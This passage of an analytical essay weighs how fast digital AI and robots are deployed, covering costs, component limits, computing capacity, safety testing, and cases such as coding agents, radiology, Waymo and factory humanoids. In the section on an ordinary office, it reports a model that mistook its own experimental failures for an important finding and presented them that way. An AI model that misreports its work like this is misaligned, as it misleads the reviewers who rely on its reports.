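| After 3 years | $0.01 | $58.32 | $58.33 | 10% |

The total cost falls quickly in the first year, but after that almost no computing cost is left to cut. Even free computing would save only the original 20%. That would bring parity forward by about two years, the time the other costs take to fall 20%.

More capable AI can save much more than cheaper AI, because it can make a robot faster and less dependent on people. In the earlier example, a $100,000 robot does an hour's worth of human work for $42. If better software doubled the robot's speed and let one supervisor look after 50 robots, that cost would fall to about $9, with no change in the robot's price.

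How soon AI will bring such improvements depends on how quickly it becomes more capable. That can't be predicted from how quickly existing capabilities get cheaper, though cheaper computing may help indirectly by letting a robot run a larger model.

### Does price or capability hold robots back?

In early 2025, Todd estimated that robot labour would eventually cost less than $1 an hour. The estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid and a 20% learning rate, so ten doublings of production would reduce the price to around $10,000. Over three years of continuous work, the hardware would cost about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add about $0.03. Todd puts the AI at up to $10 an hour initially but expects its cost to become negligible within six years.

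Todd thinks the price could eventually reach $2,000, because a humanoid uses only about a tenth as much material as a car. This step of his argument is weaker, since the cost of a speed reducer depends mainly on how precise it has to be rather than on how much material it uses.

The estimate also depends on the learning rate. If the rate were 10% instead of 20%, the robot would cost about $35,000 after ten doublings. With the same maintenance, owning and maintaining it would still cost less than $3 an hour, far below wages in rich countries.

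Todd's robot could compete with a $30-an-hour worker without getting any cheaper. Even at $100,000, its hardware and maintenance would cost about $7.60 an hour, and AI would add $10 an hour, for a total of about $18. The figure is this low because Todd assumes that the robot can fully replace a person and work around the clock, but Todd acknowledges that robots at the time barely had the dexterity of a toddler.

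If those assumptions fail, a steep fall in the robot's price helps much less. At 40% of human speed, with one supervisor for every four robots and 5,000 hours of work a year, a $10,000 robot would still cost about $27 for each hour's worth of human work, even with free maintenance and AI. Most of that would be the supervisor's wage.

Binder argues that hardware is not the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. In Binder's view, such machines can already do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

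The calculation is correct, but it leaves out speed and supervision. At 40% of human speed, a robot does $12 worth of work an hour. A quarter of a $40-an-hour supervisor's time costs $10, which leaves $2. With these two changes alone, the same $30,000 robot would take 15,000 hours to pay for itself, which is its entire three-year life at 5,000 hours a year.

The market for cheap humanoids also suggests that capability matters more than price. A Unitree R1 Air costs about $4,300, or $0.29 an hour over 15,000 hours, yet most demand still comes from research and marketing rather than from companies looking to replace workers. Denain and Rivière attribute this to how little useful work most humanoids can do.

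Edwards disagrees and thinks cost, not intelligence, is now the main obstacle in factories. One leading developer says its humanoid costs several hundred thousand dollars. Chinese robots are cheaper but less capable, and according to Edwards, the US Federal Communications Commission has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds.

At such prices, the payback time depends heavily on how many shifts the robot works. If a $300,000 robot fully replaced a $30-an-hour worker, it would pay for itself after 10,000 hours of work. That would take 14 months if it worked around the clock, but four years if it worked one eight-hour shift a day, six days a week. If the robot lasted three years, it would therefore lose money in a single-shift factory. Binder's argument holds best for a cheap robot that works around the clock, and Edwards's for an expensive robot in an ordinary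 workplace.

Even if a humanoid costs less than a worker, a company may choose a specialised robot that costs less than either. Edwards reports that the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting reach about 1,000 picks an hour, compared with 1,300 to almost 3,000 for specialised robots.

How well a robot works depends on its hardware as well as its AI. Holson considers it an open research problem whether robots can work faster on their own than when a person controls them remotely. If a skilled operator still folds laundry much more slowly through a robot than by hand, the cause could be the robot's hands, its sense of touch or the remote controls. Better AI would not fix weak hands, so a company might have to buy more expensive ones. A robot that can do the job would then cost more than today's cheapest humanoids.

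## What besides price delays deployment?

Even when a machine can do a task for less than a worker costs, someone has to supply enough machines, and organisations and rules have to adapt. Robot makers need factories and parts, and AI companies need computing capacity, which they can expand quickly but not immediately.

### Building enough robots

Denain and Rivière studied how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money was no obstacle. They would need new factories. In Shanghai, Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production of cars in 8 months. A robot factory in China could probably take 6 to 9 months at best, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but American companies could cut that to 6–10 months by converting existing car plants.

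Factory space and workers are unlikely to hold up robot production for long. RoboFab, a factory run by the American company Agility Robotics, gives a rough idea of the space needed. It has 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. If RoboFab reaches 60% of the target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars in a car factory. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is only about an eighth of the space that vehicle makers already use to produce roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the robot plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

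Parts are a tighter limit, especially speed reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A typical humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for 500,000 robots. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, impose the same limit, because manufacturers make about 2 million a year and each robot needs four. Other parts would run short later:

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
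|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These limits assume that humanoids get the world's entire supply of these parts. Other industries will keep buying them, so the real limits are lower. More dexterous hands could also triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would cut the reducer limit from 500,000 robots to about 170,000.

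Still, 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times as many as manufacturers made in 2025, and reducer production can grow. Gear makers don't need clean rooms, as chip makers do, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

### How production responded to past surges in demand

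To see what a surge might do, Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after sudden jumps in demand, mostly during wars. The last column divides the later growth factor by the earlier one:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
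| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which covers the cases they consider most comparable to robots and leaves out rubber and drones. Rubber production grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, and building the industry still took four years, even with government money. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks. No government is likely to order factories to make laundry robots, though the potential profits from replacing manual labour might lead manufacturers to switch just as quickly.

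Suppose the surge comes at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year and doubling production every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. A surge like those in the table would raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

Denain and Rivière got lower numbers when they estimated production from factories and parts instead. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Passing 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The lower estimate seems more reliable because it accounts for manufacturers spending much of 2028 building capacity rather than robots.

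Simpler machines could arrive sooner. Their central estimate is 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year, and they think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable. Drone makers can start without large factories. During the war in Ukraine, production from small workshops grew to more than 2 million drones a year.

Limits on these supplies would delay deployment longer for work that more people do. If manufacturers made 5 million humanoids a year and each replaced one worker, it would take less than three months to make enough for a task that a million people do. For work that 100 million people do, it would take 20 years at that rate, or a little over four years if production doubled annually. These times would be shorter if each robot worked several shifts.

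These estimates assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion. Capable robots could help build factories and make parts, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

### Computing capacity

Every running copy of a model needs chips, and the chips need a data centre with enough electricity. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, though supply was growing very fast. Shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, rose by about 65% in one quarter to roughly 800,000. The computing power shipped doubled, because the newer chips were also more powerful. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

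When capacity is short, AI companies can raise prices or limit how much each customer uses. If they raise prices, the most valuable work gets the chips first and less valuable work waits. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. They left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark for this reason. Those industries can still use cheaper models, but only for tasks those models do well enough.

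The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that pace, if companies wanted 20 times as much AI work as the world's data centres could supply, the shortage would last about two years. It would last about 14 months if better algorithms also cut the computation each task needs by two-thirds every year.

Humanoid production has recently grown about 4-fold a year, almost as fast as this computing capacity, but from a far smaller base. Increasing production from 16,000 robots a year to 10 million, about 600-fold, would take more than four and a half years even if it kept doubling every six months.

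Chips are also more flexible than robot factories. The same data centre can serve programmers in the morning and accountants in the afternoon, so a new digital skill does not need its own supply chain. But all uses, including training new models, compete for the same chips. If programmers will pay more than accountants, limited capacity could delay the use of AI in accounting even when a model does the work well.

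A shortage of electricity could last longer than a shortage of chips, because power stations and transmission lines often take years to build. The wait for computing capacity could also differ greatly between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A company that has to keep its data in a country with few good chips may wait longer than its foreign competitors.

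### Why physical mistakes cost more

A language model's mistake in a draft contract does little harm if a lawyer notices it before anyone signs, but a robot's mistake often does its damage before anyone can catch it.

Suppose a language model and a robot each perform 2,000 actions a day and make one serious mistake in every 10,000, or about one every five days. If each of the model's mistakes costs $5 to correct, they cost an average of $1 a day. If each of the robot's mistakes breaks $1,000 worth of goods, they cost an average of $200 a day, most of what a worker earns in an eight-hour shift at $30 an hour. The robot would have to make only one mistake in 2 million actions to match the model's $1 a day.

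A robot's shape can make it harder to deploy safely. An industrial arm usually stops in place when someone cuts its power, and a fence keeps people away from it. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop can make it fall, possibly onto someone nearby. Until engineers solve this problem, employers may have to keep humanoids away from people, which would remove much of the benefit of a robot that can share a human workplace.

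### How long it takes to prove a machine safe

Rare accidents are hard to rule out. If a machine has an accident rate of p per hour, the chance that it works for n hours without an accident is

e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below p per hour, a tester needs about 3/p hours without an accident, because the chance of going that long without one at a rate of p is about 5%. A regulator who wants fewer than one serious accident per million hours would need about 3 million accident-free hours. If one accident happened during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

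The time this takes depends on how many robots are in the test. With each robot working 5,000 hours a year:

| Robots in the test | Time to reach 3 million hours |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 3 weeks |

A regulator may not allow a large fleet of robots until it has seen evidence that they are safe, but a smaller fleet takes longer to gather that evidence. Manufacturers can begin in places with few people and expand from there, although a robot's record in an empty warehouse is weak evidence of its safety in a nursing home. They can also test in simulation, provided it reproduces slippery floors and unpredictable people well enough. They may have to repeat some of the testing after a software update that changes how the robot moves.

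Liability can also delay deployment. If a care robot drops a patient, the fault could lie with a motor, the AI model, the nursing home's instructions or a remote operator. The companies involved have reason to blame each other, and it may take contracts and court cases to settle who pays. Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims, and a new machine has none, so they may charge early buyers more or refuse to cover some uses. The delay probably varies a lot by country and task.

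### Digital work that faces the same demands

Developers can test digital AI on millions of old records in a few days without hurting anyone, but such tests can be misleading. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the American health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already noticed the problem.

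Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns have made the use of AI lag decades behind its invention in some high-stakes fields. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that even if AI speeds up drug discovery, each drug would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether better institutions and computer simulation could shorten the trials.

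Rules can delay AI even where it poses no physical danger, as with legal advice. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice as a case where protecting the status quo impedes progress. But a client who follows bad advice may miss a deadline or lose a home, so regulators have some reason to want evidence before allowing it.

Financial software can do harm faster than anyone can stop it. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Companies can let AI draft a market report with little risk, but they need much stronger safeguards before they let it trade.

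Whether work is digital or physical imperfectly predicts how long the need to prove safety will delay deployment. Whether someone can catch a mistake before it does harm matters more. A robot that sorts parcels behind a fence could need less proof of safety than a program that chooses doses of medicine.

Proof of safety may not be enough to get an AI system deployed either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

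### AI in an ordinary office

Most office work has no regulator to satisfy, but it still has to meet an employer's standards. In October 2026, Epoch tested whether six leading models could meet its standards on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

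The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

Some of the mistakes would have been hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the final report might have believed it. Finding the mistake would have required checking how the experiment worked, which could take much of the time that using AI was supposed to save.

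In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that both newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

Deployment lag starts when a machine first does a task to a human standard, so for much of this work it has not started yet. Epoch still employs designers because the AI's designs are not good enough, but an outsider might conclude that the organisation is slow to adopt AI. The distinction matters for forecasting because better models could fix the quality of the designs without any change in the organisation.

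An organisation can start automating a task quickly once a model meets the required standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, so a large bank would probably take longer to make the same change.

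### Access, trust and redesigned jobs

A new employee gradually learns where a company keeps its information and which of it is out of date, but AI has trouble with this. The benchmark AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of scattered files such as emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Newer models may do better, but a company would still have to decide which files an AI may read, especially when the files contain salaries or customers' medical details.

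Building trust also delays deployment. A manager may check everything an AI produces in the first month and only one piece in ten after it has built up a good record. But a new model may make different mistakes, so the manager may have to check everything again. Companies that switch models every few months to save money could therefore spend more on checking than companies that switch once a year.

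Even reliable AI may save little until an employer reorganises people's jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer, but notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Suppose five employees each spend 40% of their time writing reports. If AI takes over the reports, it frees the time of two full-time employees. This lowers wage costs only if three people can do the remaining work, which may be impossible if the five work in different cities or see customers at the same time of day.

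### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. They argue this even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. A hospital might get a better diagnostic model every three months and still need two years to retrain its staff, connect its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

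Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses electricity as a precedent. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained most of the benefit only after they rearranged their buildings and working methods around production lines, and learning how to do that took a lot of experimenting.

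One reply is that AI agents can do much of this work themselves. An agent could read a company's manuals, connect its old databases, write training material for the staff and test a new procedure, all in one night. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI deployment. Agents could also greatly reduce the cost of engineers, which made up most of the cost of the computer vision systems that Svanberg and colleagues studied. And an agent that can use ordinary software needs less integration. In Epoch's October test, the models could begin with little more than a workspace and an account.

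But redesigning a company is open-ended work, the kind on which the models in Epoch's test did worst. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Agents may close this gap, but until they do, people will have to plan much of the reorganisation.

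Some steps would remain even if agents became excellent planners. An agent can write a new policy, but the board has to approve it, and employees who fear for their jobs may not cooperate. New companies could avoid some of these conflicts by organising around AI from the start, but they would still need time to win customers and, in some industries, get licences.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute a more extreme view to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles, and object that this view often ignores what the obstacles are. A more modest version seems convincing for connecting software and preparing documents, where agents could plausibly turn months of work into days. It is much less convincing for decisions that the law or the company's owners reserve for people.

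### Which delays shrink when prices fall

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of checking work when another model can do the checking, and it lets a company run more trials before changing how it works. It also eases a shortage of chips if the price fell because each task needs less computation, since the same chips can then do more work. But if the price fell because an AI company accepted a smaller profit, the lower price attracts more customers without adding capacity, which makes the shortage worse.

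A price cut can also lengthen the queue for robots until manufacturers build more factories and reducer makers expand. Higher sales give both a reason to invest, but a new Western factory still takes about two years.

Cheaper robots can shorten safety testing. For $10 million, a manufacturer can test 100 robots that cost $100,000 each or 1,000 that cost $10,000 each. If each robot ran 5,000 hours a year, the larger fleet would reach 3 million test hours in 7 months instead of 6 years, provided the regulator allowed it and the manufacturer could afford to supervise that many robots.

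Lower prices do much less to shorten delays that come from waiting for people or natural processes. A clinical trial that follows patients for two years takes two years whatever the software costs, and cheaper robots do not help a court decide sooner who is liable. Low prices give companies more reason to lobby for faster approval and workers whose jobs are at risk more reason to oppose it.

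## Have digital systems in fact been deployed faster than physical ones?

If the gap in prices carries over to deployment, software should go from first success to routine use much faster than robots do. Eleven cases give a rough test, based on the dates of the first convincing demonstration, cost parity and wide use, though people disagree about many of these dates.

### Coding and translation

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little help, spread very fast. In March 2024 Devin, one of the first, solved about 14% of the problems it attempted on the software benchmark SWE-bench. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 19 months after that release.

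Anthropic is an unusually favourable case because it makes the tool, which its engineers know well. They still direct and review the work, so a tool that writes 90% of the code does less than 90% of the engineering. But programming suits early automation in most companies, because automated tests catch many mistakes before a customer sees them and a team can easily undo a bad change.

How quickly machine translation was deployed depends heavily on the starting date chosen. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. By 2016 Google Translate had over 500 million users. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched human translators on Chinese news stories. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, then asked professional translators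 to judge whole documents instead of single sentences. The translators preferred the human versions.

Wide use therefore came 62 years after the first demonstration, but before anyone could credibly say that the software matched a professional translator. People used it because a free, rough translation is good enough for a menu or a product listing. Research cited by Fortune (2026) found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. Much of this translation was work that nobody had done before, because few sellers would have paid a translator for it.

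### Customer service

Call centers have been slow to automate, even though an AI system can answer a customer for far less than a person can. The LessWrong post *where will call center workers go* estimates that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10 and that an AI call will cost pennies. It attributes the slow pace mainly to the technology not being good enough yet, and adds that customers strongly prefer to deal with people.

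In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive acknowledged that the quality of service had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again.

Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It had grown year on year in every quarter from 2009 until the decline began, and has now shrunk for eight quarters in a row. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then fell behind. That timing suggests AI is part of the cause.

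But in the Philippines, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even have contributed to this growth of almost 4%. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour is easier to trade between countries when software reduces the language barrier. AI could therefore reduce the number of call-centre workers worldwide while increasing it in the Philippines.

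Employment totals are also a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. A company can automate answers to simple questions and hire more people for difficult ones. The Straits Times mentions a 2025 study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. If every call centre achieved that and the number of problems stayed the same, they would need 13% fewer workers (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The actual fall is less than half of that, so either many centres have gained less from AI or customers are asking for more help.

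### Medical images and prescriptions

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would probably outperform them within five years. Late that year, a Google team presented software that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as eye doctors. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system that could screen for the disease without a doctor reading the image.

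Few clinics at first used AI to diagnose diabetic eye disease. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for it between 2018 and mid-2023. The database did not cover every patient, but that is still a small number when tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. One obstacle was that American doctors had no standard billing code for the test until 2021.

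Most AI in radiology helps a doctor instead of working alone. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training posts. In one study Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so even software that did this perfectly would leave them most of their work.

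Gathering evidence also took years. A Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its first results in August 2023. Among about 80,000 women, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44% without missing more cancers at screening.

An earlier tool spread much faster in the same regulated field. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, which marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, soon paid extra for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) later found that it did not improve accuracy. Doctors had adopted it quickly because insurers paid for it and a doctor still made the decision.

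By contrast, hospitals never put MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, into routine use. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979) reports that experts who didn't know who had chosen each treatment rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5% for five medical specialists. But doctors would have had to type in each patient's details, and it was unclear who would be liable for a mistake. The test also covered only ten cases of meningitis, so MYCIN may not have been ready for ordinary patients.

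### Robotaxis

In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two years later, six teams finished a second contest, driving in traffic on the streets of a disused air base. The winning car averaged about 14 miles per hour. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

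Waymo's driverless robotaxi service covered 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) says the fleet has at least 3,800 cars and estimates that they provide around 4 million rides a month.

That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone. All of California had 1.53 million rides in September, a record month, according to state regulator data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). California has about 2,100 of the cars, so if those in other states were equally busy, the national total would be about 2.8 million. Uber handled more than a billion trips a month in 2025, though that figure is worldwide and includes deliveries.

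Robotaxis are common in a few cities but still do a tiny share of all taxi work, 19 years after the DARPA Urban Challenge. However, that contest involved driving around an air base at 14 miles per hour, well short of what human drivers can do. The lag is only six years so far if it is counted from Waymo's first public driverless rides.

Regulation explains some of the delay but probably not most of it. Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving tests in 2015, but Waymo took five more years to offer the public driverless rides there. It spent much of that time making serious mistakes rare enough. A single accident can also stop a company. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December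 2024.

Price doesn't seem to have held back demand for Waymo rides. The price-comparison company Obi found in 2025 that they cost more on average than Uber or Lyft rides in San Francisco, yet passengers bought them. It is harder to tell when a ride will cost Waymo less to provide than one with a human driver. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, so each mile with a passenger required nearly two miles of driving. The cars also stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard points out that remote help increased in proportion to total miles, including empty ones.

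Once a city has approved the service and the software works there, expansion can be quick. In late October 2026, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places over the following week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Expanding coverage in this way is like deploying digital AI, but providing more rides at busy times still requires more cars.

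### Warehouse robots

Warehouses used robots to carry shelves long before robots could reliably pick goods off them. Kiva Systems sold robots that slide under a shelf and bring it to a human picker. Its first large customers started using them around 2006. Amazon bought the company in 2012 and had about 30,000 of its robots by the end of 2015. The robots work in areas closed to people and handle only one kind of object, a shelf built for them.

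Picking was harder because the robot has to handle whatever is on the shelf. In Amazon's first picking contest, in 2015, the winning robot picked 10 of 12 items in 20 minutes. The 2016 winner could pick about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, and it failed on roughly one attempt in six. Amazon introduced an arm called Sparrow in 2022 and said it could handle about 65% of the items in its stock.

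At 65%, a warehouse that sells everything still needs people for the rest. Automation has gone further in parcel sorting, since most parcels are boxes or bags, and specialised robots now sort them faster than humanoids do. Both jobs use physical machines, and the customer may even be the same company, so how much the objects vary seems to explain the difference in timing better than whether a system is digital or physical.

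### Humanoids in factories

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with 96% success.

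The project is a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how long the test lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). At an assumed 300 brackets an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean 12 mistakes an hour for someone to correct.

The Chinese manufacturer UBTech has given a figure that is more useful to a factory manager. In January 2026 its brand chief, Michael Tam, told the *Financial Times* that its Walker S2 humanoid was only 30 to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* (2026) reports the interview.

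The two results are compatible, because one measures success per attempt and the other measures output per hour. If a robot succeeds in 96% of attempts but takes three times as long as a person, it does 32% as much work per hour. DeepMind also reports that its new model works 20 to 30% faster than its predecessor. A similar gain would raise a robot from 40% of human productivity to about 50%.

UBTech announced a successor in November. The Walker S3 has more computing power and an eight-hour battery, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). A longer battery life means fewer interruptions during a shift, but it doesn't make the robot's hands move faster.

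Robots have done better when a factory gives them a single repetitive job. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) collects several results that companies have reported:

| Company | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aitu | Separating pieces of one type of fabric for sewing | 97% success, with an estimated payback time of 18 months |
| PIABOT | Electronics factory trial | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error |
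| PIABOT | Cutting threads in holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker |

In the seat-belt job, the robot at its best produced 40% more than the worker, so matching human output is no longer the obstacle for some narrow tasks. But rare failures may not show up in one trial. After 2,283 tasks without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.13%, or about three errors in a shift with that many tasks. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says its robots cannot yet run a whole production process without people. Lou expects companies to test robots in single processes until 2028 and to start combining several on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

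Robots that can do general-purpose work are much further off. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a training centre in southern China where people guide more than 100 humanoids through tasks such as packing noodles. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, and an experienced one needs about 50. The centre depends on subsidies, and staff told Reuters that it had no clear path to profit.

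Such centres exist because there is so little data for training robots. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, developers train language models on trillions of words and word fragments, while the largest datasets for robot models contain about a million recorded attempts at tasks. Simulation is cheaper, but it often fails to reproduce how unpredictable the physical world is.

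The number of humanoids in factories may grow faster than their usefulness. Tam suggested that BYD and other car makers fear falling behind Tesla if it puts its own humanoids to work. The Chinese government has a programme to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. Edwards mentions that BMW plans to use Figure's newest humanoid in South Carolina after a pilot with the previous model. Some of these buyers are probably paying to learn about the technology, so their orders are weak evidence that the robots already cost less than workers.

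### Robot vacuums and small drones

Physical machines can also spread quickly. The Swedish company Electrolux began selling a robot vacuum in 2001 for well over $1,000. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba for $199 in September 2002 and had sold more than a million robots by late 2004.

Early Roombas cleaned worse than a careful person. They moved around a room in semi-random patterns and missed spots. Many owners didn't mind, because the robot could clean again the next day and a missed corner does no harm. The robot also didn't need a licence or changes to the house.

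Small attack drones spread even faster in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Within about two years, production exceeded a million a year. Makers used parts from hobby drones, and each drone often cost a few hundred dollars. Stanford University concludes from the war that cheap robots an army can get quickly are valuable, especially where conventional weapons are too expensive to use widely.

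When a drone misses, its user loses little, although a mistake can kill civilians. The war also gave the government and the army a strong reason to accept risks and buy faster. But a human pilot controlled most of these drones, so the case shows that physical machines can spread quickly, not that embodied AI can. Radio jamming has since encouraged developers to let drones find targets without a pilot or to connect drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable.

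### Does the physical and digital divide explain the pattern?

The table lists the eleven cases. Several dates are approximate. "Wide use" means a substantial share of the work or, for new products, mass sales.

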